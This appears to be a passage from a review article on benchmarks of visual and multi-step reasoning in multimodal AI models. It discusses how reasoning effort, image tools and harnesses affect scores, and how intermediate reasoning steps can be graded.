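Long chains of inference can't explain most of these failures. Finding the odd shape out takes many comparisons, but they don't depend on each other, so the reasoning depth is only about 2. Mazes and tangled lines are a partial exception because each stretch starts where the last one ended, but people still find them easy. On a 20-item version for children, Gemini 3 Pro did better than the average three-year-old but about 20 points worse than six-year-olds.

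Chen and colleagues use Gemini's written reasoning to describe four kinds of failure: losing fine detail, switching lines where two cross, failing to imagine a solid from another side, and missing the rule behind a pattern. In one test item, winding lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to colored bins. Gemini followed the newspaper's line correctly but swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core.

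Chen and colleagues think that the models fail because they lose detail when they turn shapes into words. That is plausible, but a model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer. Their other experiment, which asked image generators to draw the solutions, gives the idea little support. The best generator solved 18.3% of 280 adapted items and none of the mazes. Drawing did not remove the difficulty, although the scores for drawn and written answers are not directly comparable.

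The January scores are now out of date. Qwen lists scores without tools of 28.9% for Qwen3.6 and 65.7% for Qwen3.8, both 27-billion-parameter models. The score therefore more than doubled without a larger model, though training on similar puzzles may account for part of the gain. Kimi (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scores 90.5% with Python, close to the adult score.

### Humanity's Sixth Sense: what people infer at a glance

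*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests everyday judgments about things that a picture or video implies but doesn't show. One of its 522 tasks is to judge whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, and another is to explain why a person stops running after a bus. Models answer in their own words, and a language model checks each answer against a list of required points.

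People scored 93.1% and GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%. Without the pictures and videos, Astra scored 6.6%, so shortcuts in the text explain very little of its score. The human score is high partly because Guo and colleagues kept a task only if reviewers approved it in three separate rounds, which left 522 of 3,466 tasks.

Guo and colleagues also sorted 8,573 failed attempts by cause. They attributed 53% to perception, such as misjudging a size or the direction someone is facing. Another 41% were failures of "latent inference", where the model did not infer something unseen, such as a motive or a hidden object. Only 5% occurred because the model reasoned incorrectly from correct facts.

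Perception failures are hard to separate from latent inference failures. In about 21% of all failures, the model missed a decisive visual cue. Guo and colleagues count these as latent inference failures, but they could also be counted as perception failures because the cue was visible. That would raise perception's share of all failures to 74%.

The small share of failures attributed to reasoning also calls for caution, because Guo and colleagues excluded tasks that require symbolic calculation and looked for ones that people can answer without working through steps. Such tasks give models few opportunities to fail at a long chain of reasoning. A model that misreads the scene may also never reach the point where its reasoning would go wrong.

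### Where the results agree and conflict

The benchmarks' results differ most on perception. Exact text made little difference on DominoBench, while perception errors were the largest group in Humanity's Sixth Sense. The pictures probably explain much of this, since a model can see well enough for one test but not for another. DominoBench uses line drawings on a visible grid, so a model can read most positions as numbers. In a photograph of parked cars, it has to judge depth and size without a scale, and many BabyVision items depend on small differences between shapes that are hard to put into words.

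In both hint experiments, advice about how to represent a puzzle or where to look usually helped models much less than the rule or the calculation itself. Models scored near zero on rule induction in Visual Cipher Bench, yet the best models have largely solved ARC-AGI-2, which also requires inferring rules from examples. One difference is that an ARC-AGI task shows which grids are examples and what form the answer must take, whereas models have to discover both in Visual Cipher Bench. Models may also have been trained on many more colored grids than original ciphers. Current models thus seem much better at finding a rule within a familiar format than at recognizing what kind of problem they face.

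Whether a model can carry out the steps depends on the model and the task. Leading models could usually use a rule or calculation once they had it. But GPT-6 Luna succeeded in only 16.7% of its attempts on Visual Cipher Bench with the rule hint. On DominoBench, small open models stayed near chance even with the full calculation. Hints also did little to help Doubao on VisuLogic in early 2025.

Neither hint experiment properly tests a long chain of steps that starts from a picture, where small errors multiply. DominoBench's last hint removes earlier steps, and the rule-induction puzzles may need few steps once the rule is known. The logic puzzles come closest, since the solver still has a large search to do after reading the hint. Astra and Sol failed 12 of 18 attempts at these, which suggests that carrying out the steps remains a weakness. However, this evidence comes from only three puzzles.

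## How far do longer thinking and image tools raise the scores?

Longer thinking and better tools can raise a model's score by a few points on one test and by more than 50 on another. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scores from 17.5% to 99.9% depending on its reasoning effort and harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each score therefore reflects those settings as well as the model.

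### ARC-AGI-3 and its efficiency score

An ARC-AGI-3 game starts without instructions. The player gets a 64 × 64 grid of colored cells and a list of possible actions, and has to experiment to learn what the objects do and how to win. In one game, black pieces move with their reflections across a mirror line, and the goal is to cover all the yellow targets. A later level adds a second mirror line that the player can move.

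The score compares the agent's number of actions with that of people playing for the first time. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, give the formula for a completed level, where h is the median number of actions among people who completed it and a is the agent's number:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

If the median person needed 20 actions to finish a level, an agent that takes 25 scores 0.64 and one that takes 40 scores 0.25. An unfinished level scores 0. Later levels carry more weight in a game's score, which can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent finished. A score of 100, the maximum, means that the agent finished every level and was, overall, at least as efficient as the median successful person. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored only 48%, probably because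 the baseline leaves out people who didn't finish a level.

The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores on games that ARC Prize has not published. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
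| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the Standard harness and less than 1 point in the Provider Adapter. An agent that loses its reasoning after every action has to work out the game again each time, and longer thinking may partly make up for that.

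OpenAI found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping its reasoning and condensing the conversation raised its score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model received the grids as text in both runs, so the gain did not come from better vision.

### VISTA: going back to earlier frames

VISTA is a harness that presents the games as images and stores every frame in its original form. The model can call up any earlier frame, enlarge part of it or read exact color values. After one board reset, for example, the model used four frames from the previous 22 turns to reconstruct the map.

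With VISTA, Claude Opus 5 scored 100 on the 25 public games, compared with 40.68 in ARC Prize's harness. It took 7,302 actions, 57% fewer than the human reference of 17,135. However, the two runs differed in more than the use of images. ARC Prize's run had stricter limits on time and actions, and its harness discarded the oldest turns when the conversation grew too long. ARC Prize's run also used high effort, while VISTA's used extra-high effort. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), there was too little time to test other effort levels.

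Han and colleagues separated some of these changes by adding them one at a time for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's harness with text grids | 13.33 |
| Images instead of text | 47.32 |
| + higher limits on actions and time | 51.66 |
| + one continuous conversation | 65.82 |
| + two files for notes | 70.05 |
| + stored frames that the model can re-examine | 94.10 |
| + exact color values | 99.00 |

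The stored frames added 24 points. The switch to images seems to have added more, but the researchers changed how they accessed the model at the same time, so the first two rows are not strictly comparable. When they later replaced the images with text grids in the finished harness, the score stayed about the same, although the model used more than twice as many tokens. Most of VISTA's advantage may therefore come from better memory and the chance to re-examine evidence, rather than from seeing each new frame as a picture.

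The appearance of the games still matters. When Han and colleagues rendered them in 3D but kept the same rules, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell to 84.12 and it took more than twice as many actions.

Both models were released after the public games, so those games may have been in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on unpublished games, which shows that a model can do almost as well on games it wasn't trained on.

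### A still image gives no feedback

An agent in a game can test its ideas. If it expects a piece to move right and the piece moves left, the next frame shows the mistake. VISTA's instructions use this by requiring the model to state what it expects before each action and describe what changed afterwards. With a still image, the agent can enlarge an area to see it more clearly, but nothing happens that would contradict a wrong interpretation.

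Han and colleagues also tried VISTA on 39 still images of mazes or tangled lines from BabyVision, the set of children's picture puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 41.0% with a single look to an average of 63.2% over three runs with VISTA, while people scored 92.3%. With so few items, the confidence interval around the higher score extends about 15 points either way. The tools probably helped, but the model still scored well below the near-perfect results it reached in the games. One reason may be that the puzzles give no feedback, though they differ from the games in other ways too.

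### How an agent inspects an image

VIALS, a benchmark by Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, has 161 questions about images that biologists interpret at work, such as microscope pictures and maps of DNA molecules. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives models these questions in a harness where they can run code and view processed copies of each image.

One task shows a gel, in which proteins of different weights have moved different distances. The model has to find spot 22 and estimate its weight from a scale of known weights. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns, in which it:

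1. enlarged the whole image to three times its size;
2. cropped the area around spot 22 and enlarged it six times;
3. measured the positions of the known weights and examined the pixels near the arrow that points to the spot;
4. drew reference lines and increased the contrast to bring out the faint spot;
5. calculated the weight from the spot's height.

The result was a molecular weight of 48.7 kilodaltons, so Claude correctly chose the range from 40 to 50. The printed label "22" is slightly higher on the scale, at about 53.

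GPT-6 Astra got the same answer in six turns by enlarging the image once and looking at it. Grok 4.7 spent 27 turns and viewed 20 images, but answered 50 to 70, apparently because it measured the position of the label and arrow instead of the spot.

The overall results show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest at 64%, solving 103 tasks to GPT-6 Astra's 101. The confidence interval extends about 7 points either way, so the order of these four models is uncertain. All four had tools, so their scores don't show how much the tools helped. The tasks also require a lot of biological knowledge, which cropping can't supply.

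### One success or reliable success?

Artificial Analysis gives credit for a VIALS task only if a model answers correctly in all three attempts. Other studies use pass@k, the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, which researchers can estimate more precisely by averaging over several attempts.

Suppose two models each try four questions eight times:

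| | Correct attempts per question | pass@1 | pass@8 | All eight correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8, 6, 2, 0 | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Model B | 8, 8, 0, 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On VIALS-AA, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but Astra was more reliable. It solved 63% of the tasks in all three attempts, compared with 45% for Kimi.

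杨 (2026), in *研究提出 Visual Harness 视觉框架* for the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that the AI company Prime Intellect tested image tools on WorldBench, the broad suite of varied images. At extra-high effort, tools for cropping, enlarging and measuring raised GPT-6 Luna's pass@1 from 57.1% to 63.5% and its pass@8 from 75.4% to 82.4%. For four Qwen models, pass@8 rose clearly, but pass@1 stayed level or fell slightly.

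Prime Intellect concludes that tools let the Qwen models solve more questions, but that the models use them unreliably. The tools may instead have raised pass@8 just by making the models' answers vary more, if the study kept WorldBench's four answer options. A model that guessed independently eight times would be right at least once on about 90% of four-option questions (1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90). Greater variation can't explain GPT-6 Luna's results, because its pass@1 also rose.

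Luna improved on both measures only at medium effort or above, and it cropped and enlarged images more often as effort increased. The gains from longer thinking and from tools thus seem to depend partly on each other. Longer thinking also appears to help without tools. On WorldBench's own leaderboard, GPT-5.4 scores 53.0% at low effort and 58.2% at high effort. However, Yin and colleagues had used the low-effort version to help select difficult questions, which put it at a disadvantage.

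### When the details are too small to see

Image tools help most when the model otherwise can't see the evidence. *RVLM-X* (Palnitkar, Kurdydyk and Lin, 2026) introduces a harness in which a model writes code to zoom, crop and measure, and can start a copy of itself to examine one region. The harness raised GPT-6 Luna's average accuracy on seven public benchmarks from 74.0% to 77.5%, and its accuracy on 1,000 questions about large computer-generated maps from 19.7% to 71.4%.

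The gain on maps was much larger, largely because Luna without the harness received only a single reduced copy of the map, in which the codes that identify each place were only about 3 pixels high. Adding full-resolution sections of the map to the same prompt was enough to raise the score to 55.5%, so more than two thirds of the total gain could come from making the codes readable.

Answering repeatedly helped less than looking at the image more closely. Palnitkar and colleagues had Luna answer the open questions of two public benchmarks many times from the reduced image, then took a vote. Accuracy stopped improving after three answers and remained 7 to 9 points below that of the full harness.

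Adding measuring tools, calls to copies of the model, answer checks and voting to the harness raised accuracy on map questions about distances and directions from 79.0% to 90.5%, and on counting questions from 61.0% to 78.0%. Accuracy on tracing routes barely changed, from 49.0% to 48.5%. In a typical route question, the model must find the ninth checkpoint along a road that crosses other roads. Tracing a route resembles a long chain of inferences more than the other types of question do, because a wrong turn affects everything after it.

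Weaker models may not benefit. In a smaller comparison, the harness lowered the accuracy of three older models by 1 to 3 points and raised that of three newer ones by 4 to 10. For the older InternVL2.5-8B, 71% of turns with code ended in an error.

### Reporting scores with and without tools

The map results show that tools can reveal an ability that tests without them miss. Luna could answer many of the questions once it could read the codes. But tools can also do the reasoning that a test is meant to measure. In the grid of sixteen arrows described earlier, a model could write down the arrows and run a short program to follow them for ten moves. The item would then no longer test whether the model itself can carry out ten dependent steps.

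Similarly, when GPT-6 Astra could run code in ARC-AGI-3, it wrote its own maze solver for one game and then added programs to handle fights and moving guards. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The combined score may be more useful to someone who wants the work done, but it is weaker evidence of what the model can infer from an image by itself.

Developers should therefore publish scores with and without tools, along with the reasoning effort. ARC Prize now reports both of its harnesses on its leaderboard. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, accepts developers using different general-purpose settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. For tests of multi-step visual reasoning, it would also help to add a third condition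 in which the model can crop and enlarge the image but not run other code. In the arrow puzzle, that would make the arrows easier to read, but the model would still have to work out all ten moves itself.

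## Can the reasoning steps be graded as well as the answer?

Researchers can grade a model's intermediate steps as well as its final answer, which is called process evaluation. But the most reliable method so far works only on puzzles with formal rules, and the benchmark described below that uses it gives models text instead of images.

An answer alone can mislead, as the earlier grid of sixteen arrows shows. Suppose the question is which letter you reach after four moves from A. The table shows three solutions.

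| Move | Correct solution | Two errors that cancel out | One error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A points down, go to E | A points down, go to E | A points down, go to E |
| 2 | E points right, go to F | E points *down*, go to I | E points right, go to F |
| 3 | F points down, go to J | I points *right*, go to J | F points down, go to J |
| 4 | J points left, go to I | J points left, go to I | J points *right*, go to K |
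| Answer | I | I | K |

Scoring only the final answer gives the middle solution full marks and the last solution none, even though the middle solution misreads two arrows and the last misreads only one.

All the errors in the table are errors of perception. If a model correctly read J's arrow as pointing left but went to K anyway, that would be what *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) calls a process failure, in which the answer doesn't follow from the evidence the model has. The final answer would be K with either kind of error.

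### Matching the steps to a reference solution

The most direct method is to write out a correct solution in advance and compare the model's steps with it. *LlamaV-o1* (2025) introduced VRC-Bench, which has more than 1,000 items from existing tests such as MathVista, DocVQA and LogicVista. It has 4,173 reference steps, or about four per item. GPT-4o drafted the steps, and people checked them and corrected over a quarter of the data. GPT-4o also rates each solution against the reference on ten criteria, including accuracy, missing steps, repetition and invented details, and the step score is the average of the ten ratings.

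| Model | Final answers | Step score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.2 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4o | 59.3 | 76.7 |
| LlamaV-o1 | 56.5 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.4 | 74.1 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 48.4 | 58.4 |

GPT-4o has the highest step score, but another model answers more questions correctly. GPT-4o mini matches Gemini 2.0 Flash on steps despite scoring 5 points lower on answers. Both OpenAI models may write better explanations, but GPT-4o wrote the first draft of the references and graded the results, so the scores may also reward solutions that resemble its own. The step score also averages several ratings, so a solution with one fatal error can still gain points for avoiding repetition and invented details.

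*MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures that are easier to interpret. Its 837 reasoning questions have 3,865 key steps, which a solver must complete to reach the answer. About a third of these steps describe something in the image, and the rest are conclusions, including the final answer. For the first measure, GPT-4o checks which key steps appear in the model's solution. For the second, it splits the solution into steps and judges each one except those that only give background information.

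recall = key steps that appear in the solution / all key steps

precision = correct steps in the solution / all steps in the solution

In the arrow puzzle, the key steps would be the four arrow readings and the four squares reached. The solution whose errors cancel out has two correct readings and three correct squares, so its precision and recall are both 5/8, or 63%. The solution that ends at K scores 6/8, or 75%, so the wrong answer gets the better step score. A model that wrote only "The answer is I" would have a precision of 100% but a recall of 1/8, because it skipped the other seven steps.

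The table gives results for four of the models in the study, which date from early 2025 or before. QVQ and Virgo are trained to reason at length.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 51.2% | 40.6% |
| QVQ-72B | 80.2% | 50.5% | 41.0% |
| Virgo-72B | 79.5% | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 77.3% | 44.2% | 38.6% |

Jiang and colleagues note that QVQ and Virgo answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o but had lower recall. They conclude that models with long reasoning sometimes reach correct answers while skipping intermediate steps. The figures support this only weakly, because the largest gap in correct answers is 1.2 points and the 95% confidence interval around each score extends about 3 points either way. To test the claim directly, they would need to report recall for correctly answered questions only.

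About 40% of the passages in which QVQ and Virgo rechecked their long reasoning neither corrected a mistake nor confirmed a result in a new way. In a sample of QVQ's solutions, the most common problem was that the model replaced one wrong conclusion with another.

### Choosing the one valid chain

A second method avoids grading free text by giving the model several ready-made chains of events and asking which is valid. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MM-CoT*, built 5,615 such items from photographs and 2,100 from videos. Each chain has three parts: a starting condition, an event that follows from it and an outcome. A valid chain must meet two constraints:

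- **Visual grounding:** visible evidence supports every event.
- **Logical coherence:** each event could plausibly lead to the next, given physics and common sense.

Every wrong option breaks exactly one constraint. Suppose a photograph shows a cyclist in a helmet riding through a puddle. In a valid chain, the wheel might hit the water, the water spray up and the cyclist's legs get wet. One wrong option might give the cyclist a straw hat that blows off, which makes sense but isn't in the picture. Another might use only things in the picture but have the wet legs cause the spray.

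Photograph items have four options. In the easier items, the picture directly shows what leads to the outcome. The harder items require inferring unseen events in between, such as a throw and an impact when the picture shows a baseball and a broken window.

| | Direct evidence | Unseen events | Unseen events, without the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.6% | 79.8% | 18.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 47.8% | 7.9% |
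| GPT-5 | 63.6% | 44.6% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.8% | 43.9% | 9.5% |

The models lost 18 to 20 points when they had to fill in unseen events, while people lost 8. On videos, the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 32.0% overall and people scored 82.6%.

Some of these scores are suspiciously low. Random guessing on four options should give about 25%, yet without the picture, every model scored below 10% on the harder items. On the hardest videos, which have five options, five models scored exactly 0%. Refusals or unreadable responses might explain this, but then the test partly measures whether models answer in the required form.

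Chen and colleagues also report that MM-CoT correlates weakly with existing benchmarks, and take this as a sign that it measures something new. They give no coefficient, so the strength of the correlation is unknown. Inconsistent scoring could also lower the correlation.

Even with clean scores, choosing a valid chain is a different task from producing one. A model can rule out a chain as soon as it finds one absent object and never has to work out the steps itself. The chains are also short, with just two links between three events.

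### Checking every move by program

A program can check any partly filled board in a pencil puzzle, such as Sudoku, against the puzzle's rules. For *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, Waugh (2026) collected 62,231 pencil puzzles from an online puzzle community and selected 300 for testing, 15 from each of 20 types. A solver program confirmed that every puzzle has exactly one solution. After any move, another program can check the board and report which rule the move broke and where, such as "Two shaded cells are adjacent". According to Approximate Labs' *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark* (2026), the grading uses no language model.

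The models receive the board as text, never as an image. In agentic mode they can also request a drawing, but it arrives as code that describes the shapes in text. The scores are therefore evidence about multi-step reasoning in text, not about vision.

Waugh tested 51 models in two ways. In direct mode, the model must return all the moves for a puzzle in a single reply. GPT-5.2 solved 0.3% of the puzzles without reasoning and 27.0% at extra-high reasoning effort. At the extra-high setting, 35% of its requests ended without a response, apparently because of a time limit, so it solved about 42% of the puzzles it answered. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking solved 27.3% of the puzzles.

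In agentic mode, the model can make a few moves, have the program check them, and then correct its mistakes. On the same 84 puzzles, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 20.2% to 56.0%, but Claude's only from 28.6% to 33.3%. Each result comes from a single run, and the confidence interval around GPT-5.2's 56.0% extends nearly 11 points either way. Waugh did not test people on the puzzles. The models predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so the scores don't show what the strongest models can do now.

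The number of moves in a solution explains only 9% of the variation in how often models solved a puzzle, while how much a standard compression program can shrink the list of moves explains 39%. So long solutions with a repeating pattern seem easier than shorter ones in which each move requires a new decision.

A legal move can still be wrong. Suppose the solution to one row of a small Sudoku is 1, 2, 3, 4. If a model writes 3 in the second square, the move passes a rule check as long as the row, column and block contain no other 3. The mistake shows up only later, when the 3 that belongs in the third square can't be placed. Passing every check so far therefore doesn't prove that a model deduced its moves correctly, although researchers could compare each move with the known solution.

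Feedback also lets a model work by trial and error. In one published run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 214 tool calls and restarted the puzzle 62 times before solving it. The headline scores count only finished puzzles, so a solution found this way counts as much as one found by deduction alone.

### Right answers with poor explanations: the Turkish study

*Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?* (Sule, Ince and colleagues, 2026) combines 5,240 visual puzzles from four sources, using 4,840 for training and 400 for testing. One source has Turkish questions from preparation material for a gifted-student program. The other three are the English sets MM-IQ, VisualPuzzles and PuzzleVQA, which the researchers translated into Turkish.

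Gemini 2.5 Flash rated solutions to PuzzleVQA items from 0 to 100 on three qualities. It received the solutions in pairs, without the names of the models that wrote them.

| | Qwen3-VL-Flash | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 89% | 100% |
| Logical consistency | 50 | 90 |
| Conciseness and clarity | 36 | 90 |
| Agreement with the reference solution | 42 | 86 |

Sule and colleagues report that some correct answers rested on flawed reasoning, but they don't give a rate, and it can't be worked out from the table. An average consistency of 50 could mean that half of Qwen's solutions were sound and half worthless, or that nearly all were mediocre.

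The 89% is also hard to interpret because the models may have seen the correct answer before writing the rated solutions, as they did when the researchers used them to write training solutions earlier in the study. If so, Qwen was justifying a known answer instead of finding one, and a poor explanation beside a correct answer would be unsurprising. The judge also comes from the same developer as the model it preferred.

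The training results are similarly ambiguous. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the test items rose from 24.7% to 48.8% after it was trained on Gemini 3 Pro's solutions to PuzzleVQA and MM-IQ. It rose from 34% to 72% on PuzzleVQA, whose questions come from a small set of templates, but only from 16% to 22% on VisualPuzzles and from 24% to 27% on the Turkish questions. Sule and colleagues consider the overall gain evidence that models can learn logical deduction, but the model may mostly have learned the templates.

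### Can we trust the graded steps?

Judge models make mistakes. In *MMErroR*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave 12 vision-language models 1,997 examples that each contain one reasoning error. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, identified the type of error in 66.65% of cases. This result doesn't measure the error rate of the judges above, because naming an error's type is harder than noticing a wrong step, and those judges had reference steps to compare with. Still, it is a reason to test a judge before relying on it. VisualProcessBench makes such tests possible by labeling each step in a set of solutions as correct or incorrect, and *Grounding the Score* (2026) uses these labels to evaluate programs that verify steps.

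A valid solution may also differ from the reference. In the arrow puzzle, a model could work backward from each possible answer and never write the expected steps. MME-CoT reduces this problem by having annotators list every method they can think of and calculating recall against the closest one. A solution that uses an unlisted method still loses recall, but its steps can count as correct for precision. In MM-CoT, by contrast, a supposedly wrong chain may be defensible, and reviewers discarded 12.4% of the visually correct chains for this reason. Pencil Puzzle Bench largely avoids these problems because each puzzle has one solution and the model can enter the moves in any order.

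A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and this is the hardest objection to grading the steps. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that intermediate reasoning more often reinforced a model's early prediction than revised it. On ScienceQA, most models were already accurate after a small part of their reasoning, and the remaining steps changed little. A judge that grades those later steps may then be grading a justification for an answer the model had already reached. But models trained to reason did gain from additional steps, so at least some of what they write contributes to the answer.

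This last objection doesn't apply to program-checked moves, because the moves are the solution itself, not an account of it. The program can check whether a square is shaded without needing a judge, regardless of what the model computed internally. But the moves don't show why the model chose them, so a lucky guess looks the same as a deduction.

Checking steps with a program works for a much narrower range of tasks. A program can check a Sudoku, but there are no complete formal rules for deciding why someone in a photograph is running or whether an insurance policy covers a crash. Even for puzzles, Waugh's scores don't measure whether a model can read the board from a picture. The software can draw each board as an image, so the same checks would work for a model that has to read the puzzle first.
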